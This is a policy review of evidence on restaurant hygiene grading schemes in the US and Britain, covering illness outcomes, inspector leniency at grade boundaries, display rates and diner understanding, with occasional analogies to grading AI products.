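
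Adding the term alone does not remove the effect. When Ho and colleagues kept the rest of California as the comparison and the original list of diseases, compulsory display was still associated with a statistically significant fall of about 18% over 1995 to 1999. The effect became indistinguishable from zero only when they also either compared Los Angeles with southern California instead or added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that Jin and Leslie had left out, to the list of diseases. Los Angeles and the rest of the state had followed parallel trends before 1998 only when campylobacter was included.

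The null result is also imprecise. With southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory display from 1995 to 1999 is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. The new analysis removes the evidence for a 20% reduction but doesn't rule out a smaller one. A reduction of 5% or 10% would be worthwhile, but it would probably be too small to detect in these data.

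### The reply and the rejoinder

Jin and Leslie's 2019 reply defended the original conclusion in a narrower form. Admissions fell sharply in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have benefited nearby counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison group.

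The two sides had moved closer by then. According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie accepted that results with the interaction term are "more trustworthy", and that media attention, political pressure and education efforts could each be mixed up with the effect of the cards. They still disagreed about how to interpret the similar fall across southern California.

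Handan-Nader and Ho think spillover is a much less likely explanation than eggs. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford, Connecticut, is from New York City. Few people travel that far to eat out. They also argue that a spillover should start in Los Angeles and reach the other counties gradually, but the model shows an effect in the first quarter of 1998 that is the same size everywhere. Jin and Leslie's records make such an early effect harder to explain, because inspectors had not yet issued cards to most restaurants in that quarter. Some Los Angeles owners may have cleaned up before the inspector came, but it is difficult to see why owners in San Diego would have.

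When the data are extended back two years, to 1993, Los Angeles fails the test for parallel trends against northern California and against the rest of the state as a whole, but passes against the south. The decline relative to the north remains in the longer data, at about 22% for compulsory display, so Jin and Leslie are right that it exists. But the north did not have the outbreak, and a region recovering from an outbreak will improve faster than one that never had it. Handan-Nader and Ho also looked at diseases other than salmonella and found no 20% drop in any that had followed similar trends before grading.

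Researchers disagree about whether cleaner restaurant kitchens would prevent many Campylobacter infections. Jin and Leslie argued that they would not, because the bacterium rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants. Handan-Nader and Ho replied that one American study linked restaurant meals to nearly half of laboratory-confirmed cases. Both observations could be true, since most people who catch Campylobacter are not part of any recognised outbreak.

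The Los Angeles ordinance that introduced grade cards also required restaurant managers to obtain a food safety certificate. Ho and colleagues report that the head of the health department called the whole package a "Marshall Plan for restaurant inspections". Cities also did not join at random. Jin and Leslie attributed the different dates on which cities joined to bureaucratic delay, but the seven cities in Ho and colleagues' data that never joined had a median household income of about $83,000, nearly twice that of cities that joined in 1998. This makes comparisons between neighbouring cities in the county weaker evidence than a natural experiment would be.

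*A, B, or C?*, from the policy group CityHealth, still cites a 13.1% decrease in hospital admissions in Los Angeles. The figure resembles one from a 2005 follow-up by Simon, Leslie and colleagues, which covered 1993 to 2000 and used appendicitis as the unrelated illness. Ho and colleagues found the same two problems in that study. The southern counties without new grades showed a similar "effect", and it disappeared when the researchers added the interaction term.

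The critics did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the dispute does not affect the evidence that restaurants got higher scores and customers responded to grades. But nobody has convincingly shown that fewer people fell ill. One possible reason is that inspection points are a weak guide to the risk of illness. Ho and colleagues describe the evidence linking scores to outbreaks as quite mixed, partly because a kitchen's condition changes from day to day and inspectors apply different standards.

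### New York

Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, looked for an effect of grading on laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases, a better measure of illness than hospital admissions. They compared the city with the rest of the state from 1994 to 2015, which gave them 17 years of data before the first full year of grading.

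Their method, segmented regression, fits a trend to each period and tests whether the trend changes when a policy begins. The city had scored restaurants with points since 2005 and added letter grades in 2010, so they tested both dates. They found no extra decline in the city after point scoring began. After letter grades began, cases in the city fell 5.3% a year faster than in the rest of the state, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 8%. From 2010 to 2015, the rate fell from 15.9 to 10.7 cases per 100,000 people in the city and from 12.9 to 11.7 in the rest of the state.

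This fits the idea that a score has little effect until customers can see it in a simple form. But Firestone and Hedberg also ran a smaller analysis that separated the counties around the city from the rest of the state. After 2010, cases fell 8.8% a year in the city and 7.5% a year in the surrounding counties, where the city's grades did not apply. Most of the city's decline therefore also occurred in places without its grades. The paper reports no test of whether the 1.3-point difference is more than chance.

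Firestone and Hedberg suggest that the suburbs benefited from the city's cleaner restaurants. Health officials record a case where the patient lives, and about 550,000 people commute into Manhattan from outside the city. Spillover is more believable here than between Los Angeles and San Diego, because commuters buy lunch in the city every working day. But most suburban residents do not work in Manhattan, and those who do eat many of their meals at home. If grading were the main cause, the suburbs should have improved much less than the city. A regional change in the food supply would explain the figures at least as well, and the north-eastern states had had a long salmonella epidemic from eggs.

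The city's rate also had more room to fall, because it had been well above that of the rest of the state since 1994. It was already falling before either policy, and after 2010 the two averages were about the same. Changes in detection also make the effect of grading harder to judge. New York City made electronic laboratory reporting compulsory in 2006 and joined a programme to improve salmonella surveillance in 2009. Firestone and Hedberg note that better surveillance should have raised the city's count, which would hide some of the benefit of grading. But if it raised the count mainly before 2010, it could also have hidden an earlier decline and made the later one look like a new trend.

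Even if the extra decline came from the city's restaurants, the posted letter grades may not have caused it. The city also changed how often inspectors visited, increased the risk of fines, improved its online information and offered more training. Firestone and Hedberg say they could not determine which of these contributed most, and describe their result as an association. An AI regulator could test more often and fine more heavily without publishing grades.

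### Britain

The British evaluation had one advantage over the American studies because many areas began the same scheme at slightly different times. The Food Standards Agency commissioned it from the Policy Studies Institute, a research centre at the University of Westminster. Salis, Jabin and Morris (2015) reported the statistical analysis in *Evaluation of the impact of the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, and Vegeris combined the results with interviews and surveys. The study compared local authorities that started a national scheme in the 2010/11 financial year with those that had not, and followed both for two years.

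England, Wales and Northern Ireland used the 0 to 5 ratings, and there the scheme improved compliance with hygiene law by a small but measurable amount:

| Share of food businesses | Effect of the rating scheme | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 3 or above, or equivalent | +2.0 percentage points | First year |
| Rated 5, or equivalent | +3.3 percentage points | By the end of the second year |
| Rated 0 or 1, or equivalent | −1.9 percentage points | First year |
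| Rated 0 or 1, or equivalent | −1.7 percentage points | Second year |

The scheme moved about one business in fifty out of the bottom two ratings. This effect is less modest than it sounds, because few businesses are that bad to begin with. Some areas had run their own rating schemes since about 2000, so the study may understate what a first scheme would achieve. But it measured success by the inspectors' own assessments, which can become more lenient once the results are public.

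Scotland's pass scheme had no statistically significant effect on compliance, although the estimates mostly pointed the same way. The evaluation doesn't show whether a six-step scale works better than a pass mark, because weaker publicity may explain the difference. Scottish customers were less aware of their scheme, and Scottish businesses reported fewer questions from customers about it.

The owners' answers help separate the company response from the user response. Most did not believe that their customers used the ratings, but the vast majority thought it important to be rated above their competitors. Pride and reputation mattered to them as well as trade. In 2014, when display was still voluntary outside Wales, about half of businesses displayed no sticker or certificate. The ratings seem to have improved some kitchens with rather little help from diners. An AI company may also care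 how it compares with a rival, though a local café owner probably takes a poor rating more personally than a large company does.

The evaluation's findings on illness are much weaker. Researchers had local illness figures only for England and Wales, where they tried three sets of data. Formally reported food poisoning fell significantly in the first year, but the result did not last into the second. Neither set of laboratory data showed a significant effect on salmonella or campylobacter. Three measures over two years make six tests, and if these were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level even if the scheme did nothing. The researchers concluded that the data were too poor for a reliable estimate.

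The Food Standards Agency's *Evidence of relationship between food business hygiene compliance and measures of food* explains why such estimates are difficult. Many people who fall ill never report it, officials can rarely trace an illness to a particular business, and local authorities record cases differently. Some patients also catch the illness from another person rather than from food. *Food hygiene, deprivation, types of premises and rates of gastrointestinal illnesses* found no relationship between the average hygiene scores of British local authorities and laboratory-detected stomach illness, but cautions that laboratories detect only a small proportion of cases.

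Wales and Northern Ireland nevertheless made it compulsory to display the ratings. The Food Standards Agency's *Annex D* describes the evaluation as part of the case for doing the same in England, while acknowledging that it produced no reliable estimate for illness. Compulsory display is defensible if better compliance is worth having for its own sake. But a regulator using restaurant ratings to justify an AI registry would have to say whether it expected better compliance or less harm, since the British evidence supports only the first.

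### Seventy American agencies

Another way to study grading is to compare many inspection agencies. Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024), in *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne*, surveyed local agencies in the United States and linked their answers to federal records of restaurant outbreaks from 2016 to 2018. Their main analysis covered 70 agencies that had a system for receiving public complaints.

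Agencies that used letter grades had 93% fewer reported outbreaks than those that did not, after adjustment for the number of restaurants, inspections, complaints and several other factors. Agencies that used numerical scores had almost three times as many as those without scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that letters put more pressure on restaurants because people find them easier to interpret. But disclosing the results, online or at the restaurant, made no significant difference. If letters worked by informing diners, one would expect disclosure to matter too. In these data, agencies that used letter grades also tended to have results displayed at the restaurant, so the two effects are hard to separate.

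The printed result for letter grades contains an error. The estimated ratio is 0.074, where 1 would mean no difference, but the printed 95% interval of 0.186 to 0.295 excludes that estimate. The likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, because the published standard error implies a lower limit of about 0.0186. With that correction, letter grades would be associated with between 70% and 98% fewer outbreaks.

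Even the low end of that range is far larger than anything Jin and Leslie claimed for Los Angeles, which is a reason for caution. The survey is small, and Kim and colleagues say it was underpowered. Only 17.7% of the agencies contacted for the original survey answered it, and about half of those answered the follow-up. The study also compares different places in the same years, so it cannot show what happened to any of them when grading began. A well-run health department might adopt letter grades and also prevent outbreaks for other reasons.

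The number of reported outbreaks also depends on how well an agency looks for them. Agencies with a central database of complaints reported about twice as many outbreaks as those without one, presumably because the database lets officials notice that several complaints concern the same restaurant. An AI regulator that opened a registry would probably start collecting complaints more carefully at the same time, so its count of incidents could rise in the first year even if the products were becoming safer.

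## Inspection records: did kitchens get cleaner or grades easier?

Because illness is hard to count, much of the case for grading relies on inspectors' own records. These cover nearly every restaurant, and in both Los Angeles and Britain the scores improved after they became public.

A score depends on the state of the kitchen that day, what the inspector notices and how many points the inspector decides to deduct. Publishing grades can change all three. An owner may clean more thoroughly all year, or only when a visit is due. Inspectors may also overlook a violation to spare a restaurant a B, as Jin and Leslie suspected in Los Angeles. So a drop in recorded violations does not by itself show that the food became safer.

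### New York after 2010

The most detailed evidence in favour of New York's grades comes from the city's own Health Department. In *Impact of a Letter-Grade Program on Restaurant Sanitary Conditions and Diner Behavior*, Wong, McKelvey and colleagues (2015) analysed inspections of 43,448 restaurants in the three years before and the three years after letter grades began in July 2010. They used the inspector's score, before any appeal, from the first inspection of each cycle, which is unannounced and follows the longest gap between inspections.

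In July 2010, 31% of restaurants had scored in the A range at their most recent initial inspection, up from 28% two years earlier. By July 2013, 46% had. The median score improved from 20 points to 17, and the share in the C range fell from 27% to 22%. After adjusting for the season, chain membership and differences between restaurants, Wong and colleagues estimated that the chance of an A-range score was 35% higher in the third year of grading than before grading began. In the first year it was 13% lower, which they attribute to the city starting with restaurants that had done badly under the old rules.

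The rise from 31% to 46% may exaggerate the improvement. Since 2010 inspectors have returned much sooner to restaurants with poor scores, so a poor score stays on the record for less time than a good one. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, pointed out that the number of A's on display would therefore grow even if inspectors gave out scores at random. The same arithmetic applies to each restaurant's latest first inspection. Suppose that nothing about the scoring changed in 2010, so that 31% of first inspections still ended in the A range, 42% in the B range and 27% in the C range. The next cycle would begin roughly 12, 7 and 5 months later respectively. The share of restaurants with a latest score in the A range would then settle at:

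(0.31 × 12) ÷ (0.31 × 12 + 0.42 × 7 + 0.27 × 5) = 46%

That matches the 2013 figure, even though the calculation assumes no improvement. It also assumes that each restaurant's score is pure luck, and the distortion shrinks if clean restaurants tend to stay clean. The estimated 35% gain is better evidence because it uses every first inspection and accounts for the extra visits to weak restaurants. But it has no comparison city, because Wong and colleagues could not find one with similar rules and scoring.

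*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015) also found a delayed gain. In the main model, scores at first inspections got worse by about 1.2 points when grading began, then improved by about a third of a point each quarter, so they took roughly a year to become better than before grading. At the inspections that decided the grade, which include second attempts, scores immediately improved by about 4 points. Owners evidently did much better when they knew an inspector would be back within weeks.

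The kinds of violation also matter. Wong and colleagues give the average points per restaurant at first inspections:

| Violation | Year before grading | Third year of grading |
|---|---|---|
| Vermin | 3.33 | 2.95 |
| Inadequate hand-washing facilities | 1.45 | 0.58 |
| No certified food safety supervisor on site | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Cross-contamination | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Food not held cold enough | 2.59 | 2.75 |
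| Food not held hot enough | 1.39 | 1.36 |

The largest gains came from hand-washing facilities and certified supervisors, which an owner can largely fix by installing a sink and sending a manager on a course. Points for keeping food at the right temperature, which staff must do on every shift, barely changed, although the violations inspectors cited became less severe on average. Sinks and trained managers probably prevent some illness, but the pattern suggests that a published grade works best on problems that can be fixed once. An AI company might likewise add a disclosure notice long before it changed how its chatbot handles a long, difficult conversation.

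The Health Department also commissioned telephone surveys of about 500 adults in 2011 and again in 2012. In the 2012 survey, 91% approved of the grades and 81% had seen a grade card. Of those who had seen one, 88% considered grades when deciding where to eat. Ho obtained the 2011 questionnaire and found that the 88% reported for that year combined 36% who always did so, 29% who did so most of the time and 23% who did so some of the time. Only 22% to 26% of the people sampled took part, and people who care about food safety may have been more likely to respond.

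Three-quarters of New Yorkers felt more confident about a restaurant's food safety when it displayed an A, but that confidence is useful only if the grade indicates how clean the kitchen is.

### Everyone gets an A, or nobody knows why

Ho's team collected records of over 700,000 inspections from ten American jurisdictions and focused on San Diego and New York, where grades failed in opposite ways.

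San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. In late 2011, eight of its 8,941 graded restaurants had a B and none had a C. An A requires at least 90 points, and 703 food businesses had scored exactly 90 while only two had scored 89. Restaurants could pay for a new inspection, but far too few did so to explain the gap. Another possible reason is inspectors' discretion. In 1980, an inspector told the Los Angeles Times what he did when a restaurant had 89 points: "I usually warn somebody at that point. It's a judgment call."

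A city can also inflate grades by lowering the score an A requires. Louisville, Kentucky, required 93 points until 2010, then 90 from January 2011 and 85 from that September. A restaurant with 86 points could go from no A to an A within a year without improving.

San Diego's underlying scores were more useful than its letter grades. A restaurant's score at one routine inspection explained about a quarter of the variation in scores at the next. Of the restaurants that scored 95 or more, 80% scored that high again at the next inspection, compared with 47% of those that had scored below 95. These scores could therefore have helped diners choose, but the card in the window showed the same A for a 90 as for a 100.

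New York's letter grades varied, but Ho found that a restaurant's score at the first inspection of one cycle explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the first inspection of the next. The chance of scoring in the A range the next time was 37% for restaurants that had scored in the A range, 27% for those in the B range, and 20% for those in the C range. Per Se, a restaurant with three Michelin stars, scored 23 points, then 8 at its second attempt, then 41 at the start of the next cycle.

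Wong and colleagues give a more reassuring figure: 79% of restaurants with an A kept it in the next cycle. This is compatible with Ho's result because Ho compared only first inspections, while Wong and colleagues counted the grade at the end of a cycle, after any second attempt. In 2013, about 46% of restaurants scored in the A range on the first attempt, and 45% of the rest did so on the second. If luck alone decided the results, about 70% of restaurants would finish a cycle with an A (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.45), whatever their previous grade. In fact, 79% of those with an A and 54% of those with a B did. So by then the posted grade did help predict the next one, though a restaurant with a B was still more likely than not to get an A the next time.

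Some of the inconsistency is desirable, since a bad result should make an owner clean up. But much of it seems to come from the inspectors. Ho describes a 2009 audit by the City Comptroller that covered 67 New York inspectors who had each done more than 100 inspections in a year. The average score was 25 points, but some inspectors averaged 15 and others 50. The city assigned inspectors at random, so they should all have seen a similar mix of kitchens. On the later letter scale, 15 would narrowly miss an A and 50 would be well into the C range.

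Ho suspects that the scoring sheet is partly responsible for New York's less consistent scores. New York inspectors had 68 scored violations to choose from, many with several levels of severity. Thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area counted for 6 points and thirty-one for 7. San Diego inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points for vermin of any kind. Los Angeles uses a sheet much like San Diego's, and its scores are about as consistent. Nobody had tested the explanation by changing the sheet, and Ho acknowledges that other differences could matter, such as how far inspectors specialise in food.

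### Bunching at the boundary

Before New York introduced letter grades, inspectors gave 1,424 scores of 13 points and 1,784 scores of 14. Afterwards, when 13 was the worst score that still earned an A, they gave 3,923 scores of 13 and 1,416 of 14. Wong and colleagues estimated the effect of this shift by fitting a smooth distribution to the scores. This lowered the share of A-range scores at first inspections from 30.7% to 27.4%, a difference they considered too small to correct for. Their method would not detect inspectors becoming more lenient across the whole scale.

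Bunching could mean that inspectors bend the rules or that owners do just enough to get an A. Makofske (2017) found a way to separate these explanations in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, using 140,163 inspections in Los Angeles County from 2014 to 2016. For eleven kinds of violation, inspectors there deduct 2 or 4 points depending on severity. If a kitchen has already lost 8 points, one such violation brings its score to 90 or 88, so the inspector's choice decides between an A and a B. The same violation leaves a kitchen that has lost only 4 points with 94 or 92, which is an A either way.

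Inspectors were 28% to 40% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the letter depended on it, although an honest inspector would have no reason to be gentler with the dirtier kitchen. This happened for all eleven violations, including poor hand-washing, which staff could easily avoid in front of an inspector. Makofske estimates that inspectors may have adjusted up to 5,921 scores to improve the letter. That is 4.2% of all inspections, but more than a quarter of those in which the choice could change the grade.

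Inspectors can also leave violations out. *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske, 2022) examined Las Vegas, where a restaurant gets an A with 10 or fewer penalty points. Until the end of 2012, each minor violation added one point, so a restaurant with 10 points from serious violations would lose its A if the inspector recorded one minor violation. From 2013, minor violations added no points but inspectors still had to record them, so the later records indicate how many such kitchens usually have. By that comparison, inspectors had been leaving out about 90% of minor violations at restaurants with exactly 10 points from serious ones.

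It is hard to write a rule that stops inspectors from adjusting scores to protect a letter grade. In 2017, for example, Los Angeles County began deducting 3 extra points for multiple major violations. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) found that when the extra deduction put a letter grade at stake, inspectors were 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction than in very similar inspections where it did not. The inspectors who responded most to the grade boundary appeared to be stricter in general than their colleagues, so a county that disciplined them might be left with the lenient ones.

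Owners can also appeal their grades. *Do the stakes in food safety inspections change outcomes for restaurants*, a study of 222,527 New York inspections, found that restaurants that appealed improved their grade more than 40% of the time. The tribunal was more likely to reduce a score when it would lead to a posted grade, and the result depended on how close the score was to a grade boundary. Some inspectors make mistakes, so a fair scheme needs appeals. But a company with lawyers will probably use them more than a small restaurant would, so an AI regulator should expect its published grades to be better than those its testers gave.

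### Do low scores predict illness?

Even consistent, honest scores would not help diners much if they measured the wrong things. Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004) analysed 167,574 routine inspections in Tennessee from 1993 to 2000 in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*. The average score was 82.2 out of 100. Among inspectors with at least 100 inspections, average scores ranged from 69 to 92. Real differences between areas may explain some of this range, but Jones and colleagues doubted that they explained much of it.

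The study also included 49 restaurants that health departments had identified as the source of an outbreak. At the last routine inspection before the outbreak, these restaurants had scored 81.2 on average, which was not significantly different from restaurants in general. With only 49 restaurants, the study could have missed a modest difference. The two most common critical violations, poor storage of toxic items and poor hand-washing and hygiene, did appear more often in the outbreak restaurants' records, so individual violations may predict illness better than the total score does.

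The total score gives a lot of weight to things that rarely make anyone ill. In Tennessee, none of the twelve most common violations was critical, and they included dirty floors, worn walls and poor lighting. Inspectors found at least one critical violation in 44% of inspections that scored above 80, but none in 1,698 inspections that scored 60 to 80. A diner who chose by score alone would sometimes have picked the more dangerous kitchen.

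British evidence is more favourable. Researchers there have linked higher hygiene ratings to lower microbial contamination of food samples. Laboratory counts of bacteria do not depend on how generously inspectors grade, so this suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in hygiene. It does not show that publishing the ratings made any kitchen cleaner, since clean businesses would get better ratings even if councils did not publish them. Contaminated food also does not always make customers ill, and average hygiene scores across British local authorities were not related to recorded stomach illness.

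The British and Tennessee results can both be right. Bacteria are common enough in food samples to reveal small differences between restaurants. Outbreaks are rare, and one may result from a single undercooked chicken on a busy night, which an inspector could not have predicted from an earlier visit.

Ho also looked for early signs of illness in New York. Calls to the city's 311 line about food poisoning did not fall after grading began, and Google searches for "food poisoning" followed the same trend as in nearby areas without grades. Both are crude measures, and grading may have made people more willing to complain, which would hide an improvement. Ho's data ended after about 17 months, before the gains that Wong and colleagues report.

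### What the scheme cost

New York's second inspections are a concession to owners, and they take up much of the inspectors' time. Before grading, 8% to 15% of each month's inspections were return visits to restaurants that had failed with 28 points or more. Ho found that this share dropped below 5% once grading began. Inspectors spent the time on second inspections instead, 58% of them at restaurants that had first scored in the B range. The worst kitchens may still have received about as many visits, because the city planned to hire twenty more inspectors and inspected low scorers more often. But a large share of the effort went into deciding whether fairly clean restaurants deserved an A. An AI regulator with a small team of testers could easily end up doing the same, especially if most requests for retests came from companies that had narrowly missed a better grade.

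Meltzer and colleagues estimate that the scheme costs about $2.3 million a year, or $245 to $320 per inspection. With some 24,000 restaurants open at any time, that is just under $100 per restaurant. The total is noticeable next to the city food safety bureau's 2007 budget, which Ho gives as $11.7 million, but the scheme would be worth the cost if it prevented even a modest amount of serious illness.

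Restaurant owners had complained that grading was a way to raise money. Average fines did rise, reaching $675 per restaurant in the first quarter of 2012, but by the third quarter of 2013 they had fallen to $353, around the level before grading. Part of the fall came from a policy, begun in January 2011, of waiving fines for restaurants that earned an A at inspection.

The effect on restaurant sales is unclear. In 2012 Mayor Michael Bloomberg said that sales had risen 9.3%, or $800 million, under the new grades, according to *What a Difference a Grade Makes*. Meltzer and colleagues found that the average restaurant's sales rose by about $8,000 a quarter, roughly 5%, when grading began. But the city was recovering from a recession, and revenue at hotels and other businesses rose too. Restaurants graded early did no better than those still waiting, and a placebo test that assumed grading had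 started a year earlier found an even larger increase. Total sales may have changed little while customers moved between restaurants, and a related study by the same group found that restaurants with an A earned more and closed less often than those with a B.

### What a grade needs before it is worth publishing

Grades have to be repeatable. A regulator can check this before publishing them by sending two inspectors separately to the same sample of businesses and comparing their scores. Unreliable grades mislead customers and give businesses less reason to improve. In New York's first eighteen months of grading, a restaurant that scored in the A range was only 10 percentage points more likely than one in the B range to score in the A range at the first inspection of its next cycle. If running a better kitchen raised an owner's chance of an A by only that much, and an A were worth $13,000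 a year in sales, as it was in Los Angeles, the improvement would add about $1,300 a year, too little to persuade most owners to replace a fridge.

The grade should also predict harm. Tennessee officials could check whether it did by comparing old inspections with later outbreaks. A regulator could repeat that comparison every few years and reduce the points for items that don't predict outbreaks. For AI products, this would require reliable incident reports traced to particular products, which are much harder to get than a list of violations.

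Finally, a grading system has to be hard to game. Makofske suggests printing the score beside the letter, as Georgia does, so that a single point matters less. *Fudging the nudge* recommends less predictable visits, because owners who know when an inspector is coming can clean up just for the visit. Ho also wants cities to release their full inspection records, including codes that identify the inspector. Outside researchers found the bunching in San Diego, New York, Los Angeles and Las Vegas only because those places had published their data online.

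These requirements are in tension. Inspectors are most likely to agree when they use a short, fixed checklist, but companies then know exactly what to prepare for. A restaurant that prepares for a known checklist still makes real improvements, such as installing a sink, whereas a company that trains its chatbot on known test questions may improve only its answers to those questions.

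## Experiments, audits and surveys of diners: who sees a grade and acts on it

A fair and repeatable grade does little good if customers never see it. The Food Standards Agency has checked every year since 2011 how many British food businesses display their ratings. American researchers have tested how people come across scores, interpret them and decide where to eat. One group also persuaded a county to introduce its grades in random order, which made it possible to test whether they reduced illness.

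### Who puts the sticker up

Businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland get the same kind of hygiene rating, but only Wales and Northern Ireland require them to display it, so comparing the three countries gives a rough test of compulsory display. In the Food Standards Agency's 2025 audit, 70% of English businesses had a sticker up, compared with more than 90% in the other two countries. In Wales and Northern Ireland, display hardly depended on the rating, and 16 of the 19 low-rated Welsh businesses had a sticker up. In England, 81% of businesses rated 5 had one, compared with 51% of those rated 4, 29% of those rated 3, and only one of the 20 rated 2 or lower.

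The sample of twenty is small, but the separate audit of 413 low-rated English businesses supports the same conclusion, since only one of them displayed its current rating. Out-of-date stickers also tend to show a higher rating than the current one. Across the three countries, the most common wrong sticker was a 5 at a business rated 4.

When interviewers asked English businesses that admitted to having no sticker on show what would encourage them to display it, the most common answer was a higher rating. The reasons they gave for not displaying it sound more innocent. 26% said they had nowhere suitable to put it, and 18% said they had never received one. Owners also overstate how often they display their ratings. In England, 86% of businesses told interviewers that they did, 16 percentage points more than the auditors found.

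In theory customers should treat an empty window as a bad sign, which would push owners to display even mediocre ratings. In England this would usually be a mistake. Businesses rated 0 to 2 make up about 3% of the total, and about 82% of them show no sticker, so they account for roughly 2.5% of all businesses. But 30% of all businesses show no sticker. The chance that a business with an empty window has a low rating is therefore about:

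2.5 ÷ 30 = 8%

Food businesses that display no hygiene sticker are almost three times as likely as businesses in general to be rated below 3. But a diner who avoided them all would pass up about eleven places rated 3 or better for each bad one. Bad kitchens can go unnoticed because the owners of many decent ones never got round to putting the sticker up. A voluntary AI rating would have the same weakness until nearly all the good products displayed theirs.

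Display in England rose from 55% in 2017 to 72% in 2024 without a law requiring it, but more stickers at businesses rated 5 could explain the whole rise. The Food Standards Agency's *The value of the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2023) reports that fifty council officers, in workshops and interviews in March 2022, strongly supported compulsory display in all three countries. The English officers thought voluntary display gave businesses less reason to comply, but they worried that enforcing display would mean extra work and aggression from owners with bad ratings.

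Some officers described low-rated owners who registered as a new business to avoid the fee for a re-rating. An app maker with a bad grade could similarly release the product under a new name, so a registry would have to list the company as well as the product.

Laws requiring businesses to display ratings at their premises also have little effect on whether they show them online. Wales requires takeaway leaflets to tell customers how to look up the rating, but only 8% of Welsh businesses with a website show the rating there, about the same as in England. Among audited businesses that took orders through their own website, Facebook or Instagram, 13 of 83 in England, 2 of 48 in Northern Ireland and 20 of 69 in Wales showed a rating on at least one of the three. Online customers of most of these businesses therefore had to look elsewhere for the rating, even in Wales and Northern Ireland, where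 the law requires it in the window. People use chatbots on a screen, so a display rule for chatbots would have to apply there from the start.

Delivery apps may put more pressure on owners than display rules do. In 2025, 41% of English businesses used Just Eat, Deliveroo or Uber Eats, up from 32% in 2024, and council officers named these apps as one reason owners ask for a new inspection. App stores are in a similar position for AI apps, although people can also reach many chatbots through a browser.

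### Noticing a grade and understanding it

In the summer of 2025 the Food Standards Agency surveyed 5,898 adults in the three countries. It published the main results in *Food and You 2* (2026), and a fuller report on the rating scheme, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme (FHRS) Food and You 2 report* (2026), followed in September 2026. About 92% of people had seen the sticker before, and 62% said they knew at least a bit about the scheme, up from 47% around the end of 2020.

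The share of respondents who had checked a rating in the past year was 55%, compared with between 41% and 44% in every earlier wave. The jump may partly reflect the agency's simplified questionnaire, introduced at the same time, though the agency adjusted some earlier figures to keep the comparison fair. Even 55% may overstate how much people use ratings, since many may have checked only once. New Yorkers also reported using grades often, but people who answer surveys on food safety may want to seem careful.

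Council officers in the 2022 workshops thought customers used the stickers at the premises, and that not everyone looked ratings up online. In the survey, 52% of those who had heard of the scheme said 4 was the lowest rating they usually found acceptable. But 71% of English businesses rated 3 show no sticker, so customers who want at least a 4 often cannot tell that a business falls short without looking it up.

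Diners can easily miss even a card on the door. Katie Filion and Doug Powell, two food safety researchers, put cards in 371 premises in six New Zealand districts for three months and interviewed 991 customers. According to the summary in *Face the face*, a post on Powell's blog, barfblog, fewer than half had noticed the card before going in. A plain letter grade attracted more initial attention than a speedometer-style dial (78% against 45%), and most customers and owners preferred it.

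People who notice a grade can also misunderstand it. One English council officer said customers sometimes phone to complain about a nasty sandwich because they think the rating describes how good the food is. Users might similarly take an AI product's grade for disclosure as a guarantee that its answers are accurate.

Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings*, measured misunderstandings of restaurant hygiene scores among 1,149 Californians on an online panel. San Francisco restaurants get a score out of 100 and must post it. Participants guessed how many of 100 restaurants with a score in a given range would have a high-risk violation, and how the scores were distributed across restaurants. A guess within five of the true number could earn a $1 bonus. Participants also said how much they would pay for a meal at the restaurant they visited most if its score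 fell in each range.

Participants underestimated how much they could learn from the score. They greatly underestimated how common high-risk violations were at restaurants scoring 71 to 85, and overestimated how common they were at those scoring 96 to 100. They also overestimated how well restaurants compared with their competitors, especially restaurants scoring 86 to 90. A score of 88 was below most scores in early 2018, when 59% of the city's inspections ended with a score above 90.

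Kim and Martin estimate that if participants' beliefs had been correct, they would have offered $2.87 less for a meal on average, about 14% of the roughly $21 they usually paid. Before answering, some participants saw a table of how many restaurants scored in each range, which closed $0.81 of the gap. Others also saw an explanation of what each range meant, which closed $0.87. Both made participants more sensitive to the score, so a restaurant would gain more from a good score and lose more from a bad one. But the explanation made participants more worried about every restaurant, including the best ones, whose risk they had already overestimated.

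The prices were hypothetical, so the dollar figures are only a rough guide to what people would really pay. The result about the table seems easier to apply. Adding a line such as "most products score above 90" to an AI grade would cost almost nothing and would help users see that an 88 is worse than most.

### Scores and alerts on Yelp

*Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) studied real customers in an experiment with the restaurant review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Yelp first began to show each restaurant's hygiene score on its page. It then added a "hygiene alert", a message that appeared only for restaurants that the city had classed as having poor conditions and high-risk violations. *Online Appendix for Digitizing Disclosure* sets the dividing line at a score of 70.

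After Yelp posted the scores, purchase intentions fell 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to those with higher scores. An alert about low scores led to a further fall of 9%. If the two falls compound, low-scoring restaurants lost about a fifth (1 − 0.88 × 0.91) of the interest they would have had. The alert used the same threshold as the first comparison, so the additional fall came from making a bad result harder to overlook. The experiment measured purchase intentions rather than meals eaten, and it covers only people who use Yelp, but these figures are much better evidence than asking diners whether they care about hygiene.

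The scores were a rating at the point of use, while the alert was closer to a registry of non-compliance because it named only the restaurants that did badly, which also limits how many meals it could affect. In Kim and Martin's data, more than 99% of restaurants that had a routine inspection scored above 70. If the remaining 1% had an average share of customers and lost a fifth of them, only 0.2% of the city's meals would move to another restaurant.

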